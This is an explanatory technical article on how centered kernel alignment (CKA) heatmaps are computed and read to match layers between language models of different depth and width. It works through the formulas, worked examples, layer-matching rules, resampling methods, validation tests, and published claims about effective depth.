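# Matching layers across language models of different depth and width with CKA heatmaps

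## What is a CKA heatmap between two language models?

A CKA heatmap is a grid of similarity scores between the layers of two neural networks. Each row stands for a layer of the first network and each column for a layer of the second. The colour of each cell shows the centered kernel alignment (CKA) of that pair of layers, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how closely the pattern of similarities among inputs in one layer matches the pattern in the other. Researchers use these grids to look for corresponding layers in networks that differ in size and design. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) proposed CKA for this purpose and tested it mainly on image classifiers. Researchers now apply the same calculation to language models.

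A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Most current models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass these vectors through a stack of blocks. Within a block, an attention part moves information between tokens and a feed-forward part works on each token separately. Each block adds its output to the vectors it receives, and the running sum for each token is called the residual stream. A layer here means one whole block, and its activations are, by default, the values of the residual stream as it leaves that block.

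A model's depth is its number of layers, and its width is the number of coordinates in its residual stream. Both vary a good deal between models. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared 24 open-weight models with depths ranging from 16 layers in Meta's smallest Llama to 80 in its 70-billion-parameter versions. Widths are commonly several thousand.

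Two models of different width have no common list of coordinates, and even at equal width, nothing ties the seventh coordinate of one model to the seventh of another. Wolfram and Schein point out that one network may generate the same activations as another with the axes permuted or the signs flipped, and that such differences are trivial. The residual stream can also be rotated. *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a reader's account of Anthropic's 2021 paper of that name, explains that because the stream is a plain sum, one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the weights to compensate, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. In trained models, however, single coordinates do carry more meaning than random directions. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales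 each dimension separately. But preferred axes inside each model still do not give two separately trained models a shared numbering.

Neuroscientists face the same difficulty when they compare the brains of two species, because the cells have no one-to-one match. They instead measure how similarly each brain responds to the two stimuli in every pair, then compare the two brains' tables of similarities. CKA applies this idea to neural networks, with prompts in place of stimuli.

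### From prompts to one vector per layer

The procedure starts by running the same *n* prompts through both models. Each layer produces one vector per token, but CKA needs observations that match across the two models. Tokens generally don't match because different models split the same sentence differently. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) could treat every token as a separate observation in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* because they computed CKA between parts of a single model. For two models with different vocabularies, the prompt is the natural unit, so one has to choose how to reduce each prompt's token vectors to a single vector at each layer.

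The common choice is the vector at the last token. In these models each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so only the last position has access to the full prompt. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) give this reason for using it in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*. Wolfram and Schein also use the last token, as do Usama and Chang (2026) in *Convergence Without Understanding*. The choice has a drawback when the prompts have little content. When Wolfram and Schein used random strings of 100 characters, the early and late layers of their models grouped the strings by their last few characters. For example, a string ending in "Uc" had other strings ending in "Uc" as its neighbours.

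The main alternative is to average over all the tokens of a prompt, but these averages can mislead. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, found that they had a cosine similarity close to 1 for almost any two words, even random pairs. One token at the start of the text had activations so large that it dominated the average, and the experiment had to exclude that position. The spread of an average also shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of tokens, so the similarity of two averages depends partly on how long the texts are. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) makes this point about cosine similarity, but the same caution applies to CKA, which is computed from inner products of the same vectors.

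Averaging may also help less than expected. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2026) used a variant of CKA to compare vectors from the language model Qwen3-14B for 1,024 image captions with an image model's vectors for the pictures. The average over the prompt's tokens did about as well as the best single tokens near the end of the prompt, but no better. After the model had written a 128-token continuation, the average over those tokens beat every individual token and scored 0.410, compared with 0.184 for the average over the prompt. The benefit of averaging therefore seems to come from text that the model generates, but most layer comparisons use only the prompt.

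The vector can also be taken from different sites in the block. The end of the block is the usual site, but Lee and colleagues sampled eleven sites in each layer, including the inputs and outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts. The choice of site can change the result. Kornblith and colleagues tested how accurately CKA identifies corresponding sublayers in transformers that differ only in their random starting weights. Accuracy ranged from 95.6% just after a rescaling step inside the sublayer to 73.6% after the addition to the residual stream. The usual site therefore had the lowest accuracy of the four they tried, at least in small translation models and with linear CKA.

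### From vectors to a grid

The *n* vectors from one layer of model A form the rows of a matrix $X$, which has as many columns as A is wide. The vectors from one layer of model B form a matrix $Y$ in the same way, with the prompts in the same order. This shared order is the only link between the two models in the calculation.

The next step is centring, which subtracts from each column its mean over the prompts. Activation vectors often share a large component across prompts, and without centring, this component would make every prompt look similar to every other in both models.

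Then form the Gram matrices $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$. Each is a table with *n* rows and *n* columns. The entry in row *a* and column *b* is the inner product of the vectors for prompts *a* and *b*. It is large and positive if the two prompts depart from the average in the same direction, and negative if they depart in opposite directions. Linear CKA multiplies the two tables entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the sizes of the tables:

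$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L)=\frac{\sum_{a,b}K_{ab}L_{ab}}{\sqrt{\sum_{a,b}K_{ab}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{a,b}L_{ab}^2}}$$

CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables when each is treated as one long list of $n^2$ numbers. Papers often write the numerator as HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which is the same sum divided by $(n-1)^2$. This factor also appears in the denominator, so it cancels. Linear CKA uses plain inner products to measure similarity between prompts, and statisticians had long known it as the RV coefficient. Kornblith and colleagues also tried a Gaussian function of distance and got similar results in most of their experiments.

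Each cell of the heatmap holds the CKA score between one layer of A and one layer of B, with one row per layer of A and one column per layer of B. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and Google's Gemma-2-9B, which has 42, this makes 1,344 cells. Computing them requires only 74 Gram matrices, one for each layer. To avoid holding the activations for all inputs in memory at once, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, split the inputs into small batches and average over them.

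Many published heatmaps, including most of those in Nguyen and colleagues, compare a single network's layers with each other. Such a heatmap is square and symmetric, with ones on the diagonal because every layer is perfectly similar to itself. A heatmap between two models is rectangular if their depths differ, need not be symmetric, and may have no cell close to 1. *Lngram* (2026) compares a plain language model with one that has an added memory module. In its heatmap, cell $s_{ij}$ is the CKA between layer *i* of the plain model and layer *j* of the modified one, and the bright region lies somewhat to one side of the diagonal.

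### Why width, rotation and scale drop out

The same score has a second form, which uses the coordinates directly:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The two forms agree because $\sum_{a,b}K_{ab}L_{ab}=\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)=\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2$. Each entry of $Y^\top X$ measures how one coordinate of B varies with one coordinate of A over the prompts. Comparing the two tables of similarities between prompts is therefore equivalent to summing the squared covariances between all pairs of coordinates, one from each layer. The score cannot be negative, and it is 0 only when no coordinate of one layer correlates with any coordinate of the other.

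The widths may differ because the Gram matrices $K$ and $L$ are both $n \times n$, however many coordinates went into them. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), even the score that unrelated layers reach by chance depends on how many directions carry the variance, not on width as such.

Rotating a layer's activations doesn't change CKA. A rotation multiplies $X$ by an orthogonal matrix $U$, for which $UU^\top$ is the identity, so the new Gram matrix is $XUU^\top X^\top = XX^\top$. Reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs also multiplies $X$ by an orthogonal matrix, so neither changes CKA. Multiplying every activation in a layer by a constant $s$ multiplies its Gram matrix by $s^2$, which cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of CKA. CKA does change when some directions are stretched more than others, as a small example shows.

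### An example with four prompts

Suppose there are four prompts: a question about cooking, a statement about cooking, a question about football and a statement about football. Layer X has a single feature, with the values $(1, 1, -1, -1)$. It separates the two topics and ignores everything else. Layer Y has this feature too, and also a second one, $c$ times $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, which separates questions from statements. The number $c$ sets the strength of the second feature. All columns already have mean zero. For $c = 1$ the Gram matrices are

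$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&-1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\-1&-1&1&1\\-1&-1&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad L=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&0&-2\\0&2&-2&0\\0&-2&2&0\\-2&0&0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The two cooking prompts are identical in layer X but have an inner product of 0 in layer Y, because they share a topic and differ in form. The entry-by-entry products of $K$ and $L$ add up to 16. The norm of $K$ is 4 and the norm of $L$ is $\sqrt{32}$, so the CKA is $16/(4\sqrt{32})$, or 0.71.

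The feature form gives the answer for every $c$. The two features are orthogonal, so $Y^\top X$ has the entries 4 and 0, and the numerator is 16. $X^\top X$ is just the number 4. $Y^\top Y$ has 4 and $4c^2$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is $4\sqrt{1+c^4}$. Hence

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{16}{4\cdot 4\sqrt{1+c^4}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+c^4}}$$

| Strength *c* of the second feature | Its share of the variance in layer Y | CKA between X and Y |
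|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.97 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.71 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.24 |

In the first row ($c = 0.5$), the score is 0.97 even though a fifth of the variance in layer Y comes from a distinction between questions and statements that layer X lacks entirely. Y separates the two without error, and a later block could easily read off the difference.

In the same example, rotating layer Y by 45 degrees at $c = 1$ changes its two coordinates to $\sqrt{2}\,(1, 0, 0, -1)$ and $\sqrt{2}\,(0, 1, -1, 0)$. Neither is a topic feature any more, and someone who compared coordinates one at a time would find no exact match for X. The Gram matrix is unchanged, so CKA remains 0.71. The score also doesn't show which features the two layers share. It would be the same if they shared the distinction between questions and statements and topic were the extra feature. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), which uses CKA to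 compare language models trained from different random seeds, also warns that a high value does not identify the shared features.

### Why directions of large variance dominate

A third form of the formula makes the weighting explicit. Let $u_i$ be the eigenvectors of $K$ and $\lambda_i$ their eigenvalues, and let $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ be those of $L$. Each eigenvector is a pattern over the prompts, such as "cooking against football", and its eigenvalue is proportional to the variance that this pattern accounts for in the layer. Then

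$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

CKA compares every pattern in one layer with every pattern in the other and weights each overlap by the product of the two eigenvalues. In the example, layer Y has the eigenvalues 4 and $4c^2$, so halving the second feature's strength $c$ cuts its eigenvalue to a quarter. The denominator uses squared eigenvalues, so the feature's term under the root falls to a sixteenth. This is why the second feature contributes almost nothing to the score at $c = 0.5$. Nguyen and colleagues note that when one pattern accounts for nearly all the variance in each layer, CKA reduces to the squared overlap $\langle u_1,v_1\rangle^2$ of the two leading patterns.

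Kornblith and colleagues wanted this weighting because they observed that networks with different random starting weights end up with similar large components, and that distances between inputs, which depend mostly on those components, are useful in practice. They also found that the patterns two image classifiers shared were mainly the ones with the largest eigenvalues. In the layer before the output, the classifiers shared about ten patterns, for a task with ten classes.

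This weighting is a more doubtful advantage for language models, because a few coordinates of the residual stream can have enormous values for reasons that have little to do with the prompt. Cárdenas Piepereit compared the middle layers of Qwen2-0.5B with those of FLAN-T5, a Google model of a different design, and got a CKA of only 0.013 to 0.015. Untrained copies of the two models, with random weights, scored 0.81 to 0.82. A measure based only on which inputs are nearest neighbours in each layer gave the opposite ranking, with 0.18 to 0.30 for the trained models and 0.05 to 0.06 for the untrained ones. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the reversal to a small number of very large activation dimensions. This explanation fits the CKA formula, but the evidence comes from one pair of models and a few dozen word pairs. Some researchers limit extreme values before computing CKA. Wang and colleagues,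 for example, clip the activations at the 95th percentile of their absolute values and scale every vector to length 1 before they form the Gram matrices.

### Why not ignore stretching as well?

The CKA score ignores rotations but depends on the strength of each feature. A network's next layer can multiply a faint feature by any factor, so one might prefer a measure that no invertible linear map can change, even one that stretches the space. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older statistical method, provides such a measure. It finds the combinations of coordinates in the two layers that correlate best. In the four-prompt example, its mean squared correlation between X and Y is 1 at every value of $c$ above zero, because layer Y contains the topic feature at full accuracy.

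CCA becomes unreliable when the layers are wide. If layer Y gains a third feature proportional to $(1, -1, -1, 1)$, however faint, its three features can be combined into any centred pattern over four prompts. CCA therefore gives a score of 1 between Y and any single-feature layer, even one whose values are random noise.

Kornblith and colleagues proved that if the width is at least the number of prompts, and the prompts' vectors are linearly independent in both $X$ and $Y$, then some invertible matrix $A$ satisfies $XA = Y$. A measure that ignores all invertible maps must therefore give $X$ and $Y$ the same score against every third layer. CKA ignores rotations but not all invertible maps. Rotations preserve the distances between prompts, so they cannot generally map $X$ onto $Y$, and CKA can still tell the two apart. In comparisons of language models, the width is normally at least the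 number of prompts. For example, Usama and Chang computed CKA from 800 problems, in models whose residual streams all have more than a thousand coordinates.

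## How is a matching layer read from the heatmap, and does the method work where the answer is known?

Whether layer 12 of one model is matched to layer 16 of another depends on the rule used to choose cells from the heatmap. Several rules are in use, and they can give different matches for the same heatmap.

### Rules for choosing a match

Let $S_{ij}$ be the CKA between layer *i* of model A and layer *j* of model B. The simplest rule takes the brightest cell in each row:

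$$r(i)=\arg\max_j S_{ij}$$

This gives every layer of A a best-matching layer in B. The same rule applied to columns, $c(j)=\arg\max_i S_{ij}$, gives every layer of B a best-matching layer in A. Swapping two layers does not change their CKA score, but the row rule chooses among layers of B and the column rule among layers of A, so layer *j* can be the best match for layer *i* while some other layer of A is the best match for *j*.

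The mutual best match keeps only pairs in which each layer is the other's best match, so $r(i)=j$ and $c(j)=i$. Barring exact ties, it gives each layer at most one partner and may leave many layers unmatched.

A fourth rule averages over several cells. If $T_k(i)$ is the set of the *k* layers of B with the highest scores in row *i*, the weighted centroid is

$$a_i=\frac{\sum_{j\in T_k(i)} j\,S_{ij}}{\sum_{j\in T_k(i)} S_{ij}}$$

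The result is a position in B that can fall between two layers. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian et al., 2026) uses this rule with $k=5$ to limit the influence of low scores.

The following invented heatmap compares a model A with four layers and a model B with six.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 | B5 | B6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
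| A2 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| A3 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| A4 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The rules give these matches:

| Layer of A | Row maximum | Lead over the runner-up | Mutual best match | Centroid with *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | B1 | 0.06 | B1 | 1.9 |
| A2 | B2 | 0.02 | none | 3.0 |
| A3 | B4 | 0.01 | B4 | 4.0 |
| A4 | B5 | 0.04 | none | 5.0 |

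In row A4, the highest score is with B5, but in column B5, A3 scores higher than A4 (0.85 compared with 0.79). Matching by column therefore pairs B5 with A3, and it pairs A4 with B6. A2 is not the best match for any layer of B, although its own best score is 0.80. Only two pairs satisfy the mutual rule.

For A2, the centroid is a full layer deeper than the row maximum because B2, B3 and B4 have almost the same score. The weights make little difference here, because the plain average of 2, 3 and 4 is also 3. When the top scores are close together, the centroid is close to the average position of the *k* best layers.

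Using the centroid has two side effects. If a row has two separate bright regions, the centroid can fall between them, on a layer with a low score. The centroid also moves matches away from the ends of the model. A1 matches B1 best, but its centroid is 1.9 because B has no layers before B1. With $k=5$, the first five layers have an average position of 3, so the centroid would place the first layer near 3 even in a comparison of a model with itself.

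None of these rules requires matches to follow the same order in both models, though dynamic programming or optimal transport can enforce a consistent matching across the whole heatmap.

### How certain is a best match?

A row always has a maximum, even when its scores are almost equal. The simplest safeguard is to report the margin, which is the lead of the best cell over the runner-up:

$$m_i=S_{i,r(i)}-\max_{j\neq r(i)}S_{ij}$$

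In the example, A3 has a margin of only 0.01, so "B3 to B5" describes its match better than "B4". Near-ties like this are common where consecutive layers are similar.

Whether a margin is large enough depends on how much it varies with the choice of prompts. To estimate this, one can draw *n* prompts at random from the original *n*, allowing repeats, keep the matching rows and columns of every Gram matrix, then centre the matrices again and recompute the heatmap. After 1,000 draws, the share in which each layer scores highest shows how stable the match is. If B4 scored highest for A3 in 55% of the draws, B5 in 40% and B3 in 5%, the data would not be enough to choose between B4 and B5.

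Every cell has to use the same draw. Neighbouring layers contain much of the same information, so their scores tend to rise and fall together from draw to draw, and the difference between them can vary far less than either score. One cell may therefore score clearly higher than another even when their intervals overlap, so the interval to report is the one for the difference.

Repeated prompts tend to raise the scores slightly, because copies of a prompt have identical activations within each model. Drawing random halves of the prompts without repeats avoids this but makes the samples smaller. If many prompts share a template, they should be drawn or left out together, because they are not independent evidence.

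Published confidence intervals often don't measure uncertainty about which layer matches best. Usama and Chang give 95% intervals from 1,000 resamples for CKA values averaged over all 91 pairs of their 14 models. These intervals measure uncertainty in the average similarity, and they can be narrow even when the best-matching layer is completely uncertain. Resampling prompts also leaves out the variation between training runs, which can be measured only with additional trained models.

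### A test with a known answer

When two networks have the same design and differ only in their random starting weights, there is a natural answer to check against: layer 4 of one should match layer 4 of the other. Kornblith and colleagues used this as a sanity check in 2019. They trained ten copies of a 10-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each layer of each network, they found the most similar layer in each of the other networks. For two networks with *L* layers, the accuracy is the share of rows whose maximum lies on the diagonal:

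$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}[\,r(i)=i\,]$$

The test left out the output layer, so guessing would be right about 11% of the time. Linear CKA reached 99.3%. Linear regression, which scores how well one layer's activations predict the other's, reached 45.4%. CCA reached 1.4% or 10.6%, depending on how its correlations are averaged, which is no better than guessing. The numerator of CKA alone reached 22.2%. It isn't divided by the sizes of the two tables, so a layer with large activations can score highly against every other layer and be picked as the match in many rows.

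This result did much to establish CKA, but the gap between the measures was much smaller for transformers. In an appendix, Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on ten transformer encoders. An encoder is the part of a translation model that processes the source sentence. Each encoder had 12 sublayers, alternating between attention and feed-forward, and the test used 75,804 tokens from 3,000 sentences. Random guessing would find the matching sublayer about 8% of the time.

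| Measure | Image networks | Transformers, after a rescaling step | Transformers, after the addition to the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 95.6% | 73.6% |
| CKA with a Gaussian function of distance | 99.1% | 96.5% | 98.1% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% | 87.8% | 95.2% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 83.7% | 36.9% |

All the measures did far better than guessing, and CCA beat linear CKA by more than 20 points at the residual stream. A likely reason is that the tokens far outnumbered the coordinates in a layer, so CCA avoided its usual problem with wide layers.

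The Gaussian version of CKA also beat the linear one at the residual stream, but its accuracy depended on a setting for how quickly similarity falls off with distance. The table uses a setting of 0.4 times the median distance between inputs. Settings of 0.2 and 0.8 times the median gave 76.2% and 90.0%. Kornblith and colleagues could tell which setting worked best because they knew the right answers.

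The site within the block where activations were taken affected the heatmap pattern as well as the accuracy. At the sublayer outputs, attention sublayers resembled one another more than they resembled feed-forward sublayers, which produced a checkerboard. Image networks with residual connections showed a similar grid, in which activations taken after the addition resembled one another and those from inside the blocks did not. Using different sites in the two models could therefore produce matches that reflect the kind of site rather than the depth.

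### The same test on pretrained language models

*ContraSim* (2023) later ran the test on BERT, a 12-layer Google model from 2018 that reads text in both directions. It used five pairs of BERT models that differed only in their starting weights. Linear CKA matched 71.7% of layers correctly on news text (43 of 60) and 76.7% on Wikipedia text (46 of 60). A weighted form of CCA matched 38.3% and 55.0%. CKA was again better, but it missed about one layer in four even though both models had the same design and depth, the easiest case for matching.

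*ContraSim* also proposes a learned measure, which scored 100% on new text from the collection it was trained on and 85% to 94% on text from the other collection. However, the measure is trained by pulling together activations from the same layer of different models and pushing apart those from different layers. This requires knowing in advance which layers match, which is not known for two models of different design.

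*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed, 2025) presents a method that does not need such labels. For each layer, the method builds a list of tokens in particular prompts whose activations are enough to approximate the layer's other activations. It then scores two layers by how much their lists overlap. This measure also matched layers better than CKA in tests on versions of OpenAI's GPT-2.

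*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) compares layer 7 of one BERT model with the other layers of that model and with layer 7 of a second BERT model that had different starting weights. By CKA, the first model's layer 7 was closer to the second model's layer 7 than to layers 4 and 10 of its own model. CKA could thus distinguish layers about three apart, a quarter of BERT's depth, but differences of one or two layers are harder to separate from the effect of the starting weights.

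Ding and colleagues also found that layers can match well and still differ in how accurately a classifier can use them. They deleted directions from BERT's last layer one at a time, starting with those of smallest variance. They had to delete 97% of the directions before CKA showed a larger change than a new set of starting weights would cause. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier that used this layer to judge the sentiment of film reviews had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%.

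### Networks of different depth and width

Kornblith and colleagues also compared image networks of different designs, with and without residual connections. In their heatmaps, the extra layers of a deeper network appeared to sit between the layers of the shallower one. The other measures showed no meaningful correspondence. This is the closest result to a comparison of two different language models, but it relies on visual inspection of the heatmaps, with no list of correct layer pairs for calculating accuracy.

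The pattern of evenly inserted layers also has limits. When Kornblith and colleagues repeated the layers of a network eight times, more than half of the resulting layers were very similar to the last one. Simple classifiers trained on each layer stopped improving less than halfway through the network. The network's final accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 93.9% for the 10-layer version and 94.8% for an 18-layer one. A row maximum within such a uniform stretch is close to arbitrary, and showing that the extra layers added nothing useful required separate evidence from the classifiers.

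CKA can compare layers of any width, but width affects the scores. As Kornblith and colleagues widened their networks, the CKA between separately trained copies approached 1, sooner for early layers than for later ones. A low score may therefore be partly due to narrow networks, and a best match of 0.6 in one pair of models is not necessarily worse than one of 0.8 in another. Scores also depend on training data. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 had similar early layers but less similar later ones, and untrained networks resembled trained ones much less.

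Two different language models have no correct layer matching to check a result against. Nothing in the design of a 32-layer Llama and a 42-layer Gemma determines which layer of one corresponds to layer 20 of the other. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, a collection of tests for similarity measures, point out that representational similarity has no general ground truth. A test that assumes in advance which layers belong together is only as good as that assumption. One of their tests relies on nearby layers of a network being more similar than distant ones, and they had to control for connections that skip layers, because these could make the assumption false. Language models have such connections around every block.

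Equal relative depth cannot serve as the known answer for models of different depth, because researchers use heatmaps partly to find out whether layers at equal relative depth match. The tests on models of identical design show that CKA can recover a correspondence when there is one, but they do not give an error rate for models that differ in depth, training data and vocabulary.

### Does a shift off the diagonal mean greater effective depth?

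Two papers from 2026 use layer matches to argue that a memory module makes a model effectively deeper. Cheng and colleagues built Engram, which looks up stored vectors for sequences of two or three tokens and adds them to the residual stream. They placed it at layers 2 and 15 of a 30-layer model and compared this model with a baseline of the same depth, total size and training data. In the heatmap, layer 5 of the Engram model aligned most closely with about layer 12 of the baseline.

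Their explanation is that an ordinary model spends several early layers assembling a name such as "Diana, Princess of Wales" from its tokens, while a lookup supplies the result at once. They conclude that adding Engram is functionally equivalent to increasing the model's effective depth. *Lngram* draws a similar conclusion for a module that derives its lookup keys from the residual stream instead of the tokens. The same centroid rule gives a shift of about two to three layers in the middle of its 24-layer model.

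The centroid's pull away from the ends cannot explain these shifts, because with $k=5$ it mainly affects the first two and last two layers. Variation between training runs is harder to rule out. Engram's shift of seven layers is about a quarter of the model's depth, roughly the resolution that Ding and colleagues found for CKA in BERT, and *Lngram*'s shift is only about a tenth. The main evidence for a real shift is that it has the same direction over many layers, but neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream, so they are not independent evidence. A useful control would be to apply the same rule to a heatmap between two baseline models with different starting weights.

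The choice of inputs also favours a large shift. Cheng and colleagues computed the heatmap from activations at the last token of named entities. They show that Engram's lookup is most active when a name or fixed phrase is complete, for example at the end of "Alexander the Great". These are the positions where the module should help most, so the shift could be smaller elsewhere in a text.

Even if layer 5 of the Engram model really matches layer 12 of the baseline, the Engram model does not gain seven extra layers of useful computation. Both models have 30 layers, so the Engram model has 25 left after the match and the baseline has 18. Those 25 layers might take the computation further than the baseline does, or they might do the same computation more slowly. The heatmap cannot distinguish these cases because it has no cells for layers deeper than the baseline's last. Extra layers do not always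 help. The image network with eightfold repeated layers reached something close to its final state early, and the remaining layers did not improve it.

Other evidence is needed to determine what the later layers do. Both papers use the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate layer and compares the resulting prediction with the final one. In the Engram model, the early layers' predictions were closer to the final prediction than in the baseline. The same was true of most layers after the first in the *Lngram* model. This supports the claim that useful information arrives earlier, but it doesn't show what the models do with their remaining layers.

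*Lngram* also includes a more direct test, which removed one of its model's 24 layers. The average score on five benchmarks fell from 52.9% to 52.1%, still above the 51.5% of the 24-layer baseline without memory, so on this average the module more than made up for the lost layer. The 23-layer model scored higher than the baseline on three benchmarks and lower on two. One of the two was MMLU, a four-choice exam on which both models scored below the 25% expected from guessing. The other was PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, where the models differed by about 11 questions out of 1,838. Because only one layer was removed, the result does not test the claimed gain of two or three layers.

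Engram's performance results fit the proposed explanation, but they also fit others. In a smaller 12-layer model, a single module worked best at layer 2 and less well at deeper positions, as expected if it does some of the early layers' work. The large model gained 5.0 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, and 3.0 on MMLU, which relies more on knowledge. This pattern could arise if the module frees layers for reasoning. But Cheng and colleagues say the module also frees attention for distant parts of the text, which could improve reasoning without any gain in depth. When they switched the memory off, the model kept only 29% to 44% of its performance on factual benchmarks and 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. They caution that the model never trained with the memory off. The result shows that factual recall depends heavily on the module, but it is weak evidence about depth.

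The term "effective depth" also has a second meaning. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) uses it for a single number that summarises how similar the layers of one model are to each other. It adapts a formula that statisticians use to count the independent observations in a series of *N* correlated ones:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+2\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)\varrho(k)}$$

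Here $\varrho(k)$ is the correlation between observations *k* steps apart. The result is *N* if every correlation is 0, and 1 if every correlation is 1. If we replace observations with layers and correlation with CKA, a stack of nearly identical layers counts as little more than one layer. Adding a memory module could therefore raise a model's effective depth as Cheng and colleagues define it but lower it by this measure. This would happen if the model's early layers came to match deep layers of the baseline and the representation then barely changed across the later layers.

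## Do corresponding layers of different language models lie at the same relative depth?

The simplest guess about two models of different depth is that their layers match at the same relative depth, which is a layer's index divided by the number of layers in its model. Layer 16 of a 32-layer model would then match layer 21 of a 42-layer model, since both are halfway through. Many methods for moving tools from one model to another rely on this assumption. Sudakov and colleagues note that most earlier work on mapping activations between models fixes the layer pairs in advance, at roughly the same relative depth.

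The strongest evidence for proportional matching comes from Wolfram and Schein, but they measured similarity by nearest neighbours, not CKA. There is less evidence from CKA, and it is more mixed.

### Nearest neighbours on web text

Wolfram and Schein compared 24 models from Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and TII, the developer of Falcon. The models have between 1 and 70 billion parameters. One of them, Falcon Mamba, is a state-space model, which carries a compressed summary of the text forward instead of using attention. As inputs, they used 2,048 random texts from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, mostly news articles, and they took the activations at the last token of each text.

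Their measure is mutual k-NN overlap. For a text $x$ and a layer $f$, let $N_k^f(x)$ be the $k$ other texts whose activations in that layer are closest to those of $x$, by cosine distance. The overlap between layers $f$ and $g$ is the average share of these neighbours that the two layers have in common:

$$M_k(f,g)=\frac{1}{k\,n}\sum_{x}\left|N_k^f(x)\cap N_k^g(x)\right|$$

Here $n$ is the number of texts, and Wolfram and Schein used $k=10$. If the neighbours were random, two layers would share 10 in 2,047 of them, or about 0.5%. The measure doesn't capture how texts outside these short lists are arranged, whereas CKA gives most weight to the directions in which the texts differ most.

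Wolfram and Schein give the example of an article about ice climbing. Layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B share 7 of the article's 10 nearest neighbours, and layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma share 6. But layers 10 and 30 of Llama share none. Many of the neighbours in the earlier pair of layers end with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Wolfram and Schein found no such superficial feature for the later pair.

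The heatmap shows a diagonal only if the two models agree at corresponding depths and the texts' neighbours change from depth to depth within each model. If every layer grouped the texts in the same way, the models could agree perfectly, but the heatmap would be uniformly bright.

The 24 models form 276 pairs, and the heatmaps showed diagonal structure throughout. Wolfram and Schein report that each layer's best match in the other model lies at roughly the same relative depth. The best matches scored about the same for early, middle and late layers. The diagonal remained when they reduced $k$ to 1 and when they replaced the web texts with film reviews, but it disappeared when they used random strings.

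### A statistical test for the diagonal

A rectangular heatmap has no single main diagonal, so Wolfram and Schein defined a wider region. Let the deeper model have $n$ layers, indexed by $i$, and the shallower model $m$ layers, indexed by $j$. The generalised diagonal contains the cells with

$$j\le i\le j+n-m$$

The heatmap cells that pair layers at the same relative depth form the ordinary diagonal when two models have equal depth, and otherwise a band from one corner of the heatmap to the other. The mean CKA score was higher in these cells than in the rest of the heatmap for every pair of models compared.

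They first checked these differences with a one-sided t-test, which compares the gap between two means with the spread of the values. The largest p-value over all pairs was $8\times10^{-7}$. However, a t-test treats each cell as an independent observation. The 1,344 cells for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B come from only 74 layers, and neighbouring layers are not independent. The p-values are therefore too low, because there are far fewer independent observations than cells.

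The block bootstrap allows for this dependence. It cuts the heatmap into overlapping blocks of 5 × 5 cells, with the edges wrapped round so that every cell is equally likely to appear. It then draws blocks at random, with repeats, and tiles them into a new heatmap of the original size. Cells within a block stay together, so the new heatmap is about as smooth as the original but loses any large-scale pattern. Wolfram and Schein made 100,000 of these scrambled heatmaps for each pair of models. The p-value is the share of them in which the band exceeds the rest by at least as much as in the real heatmap.

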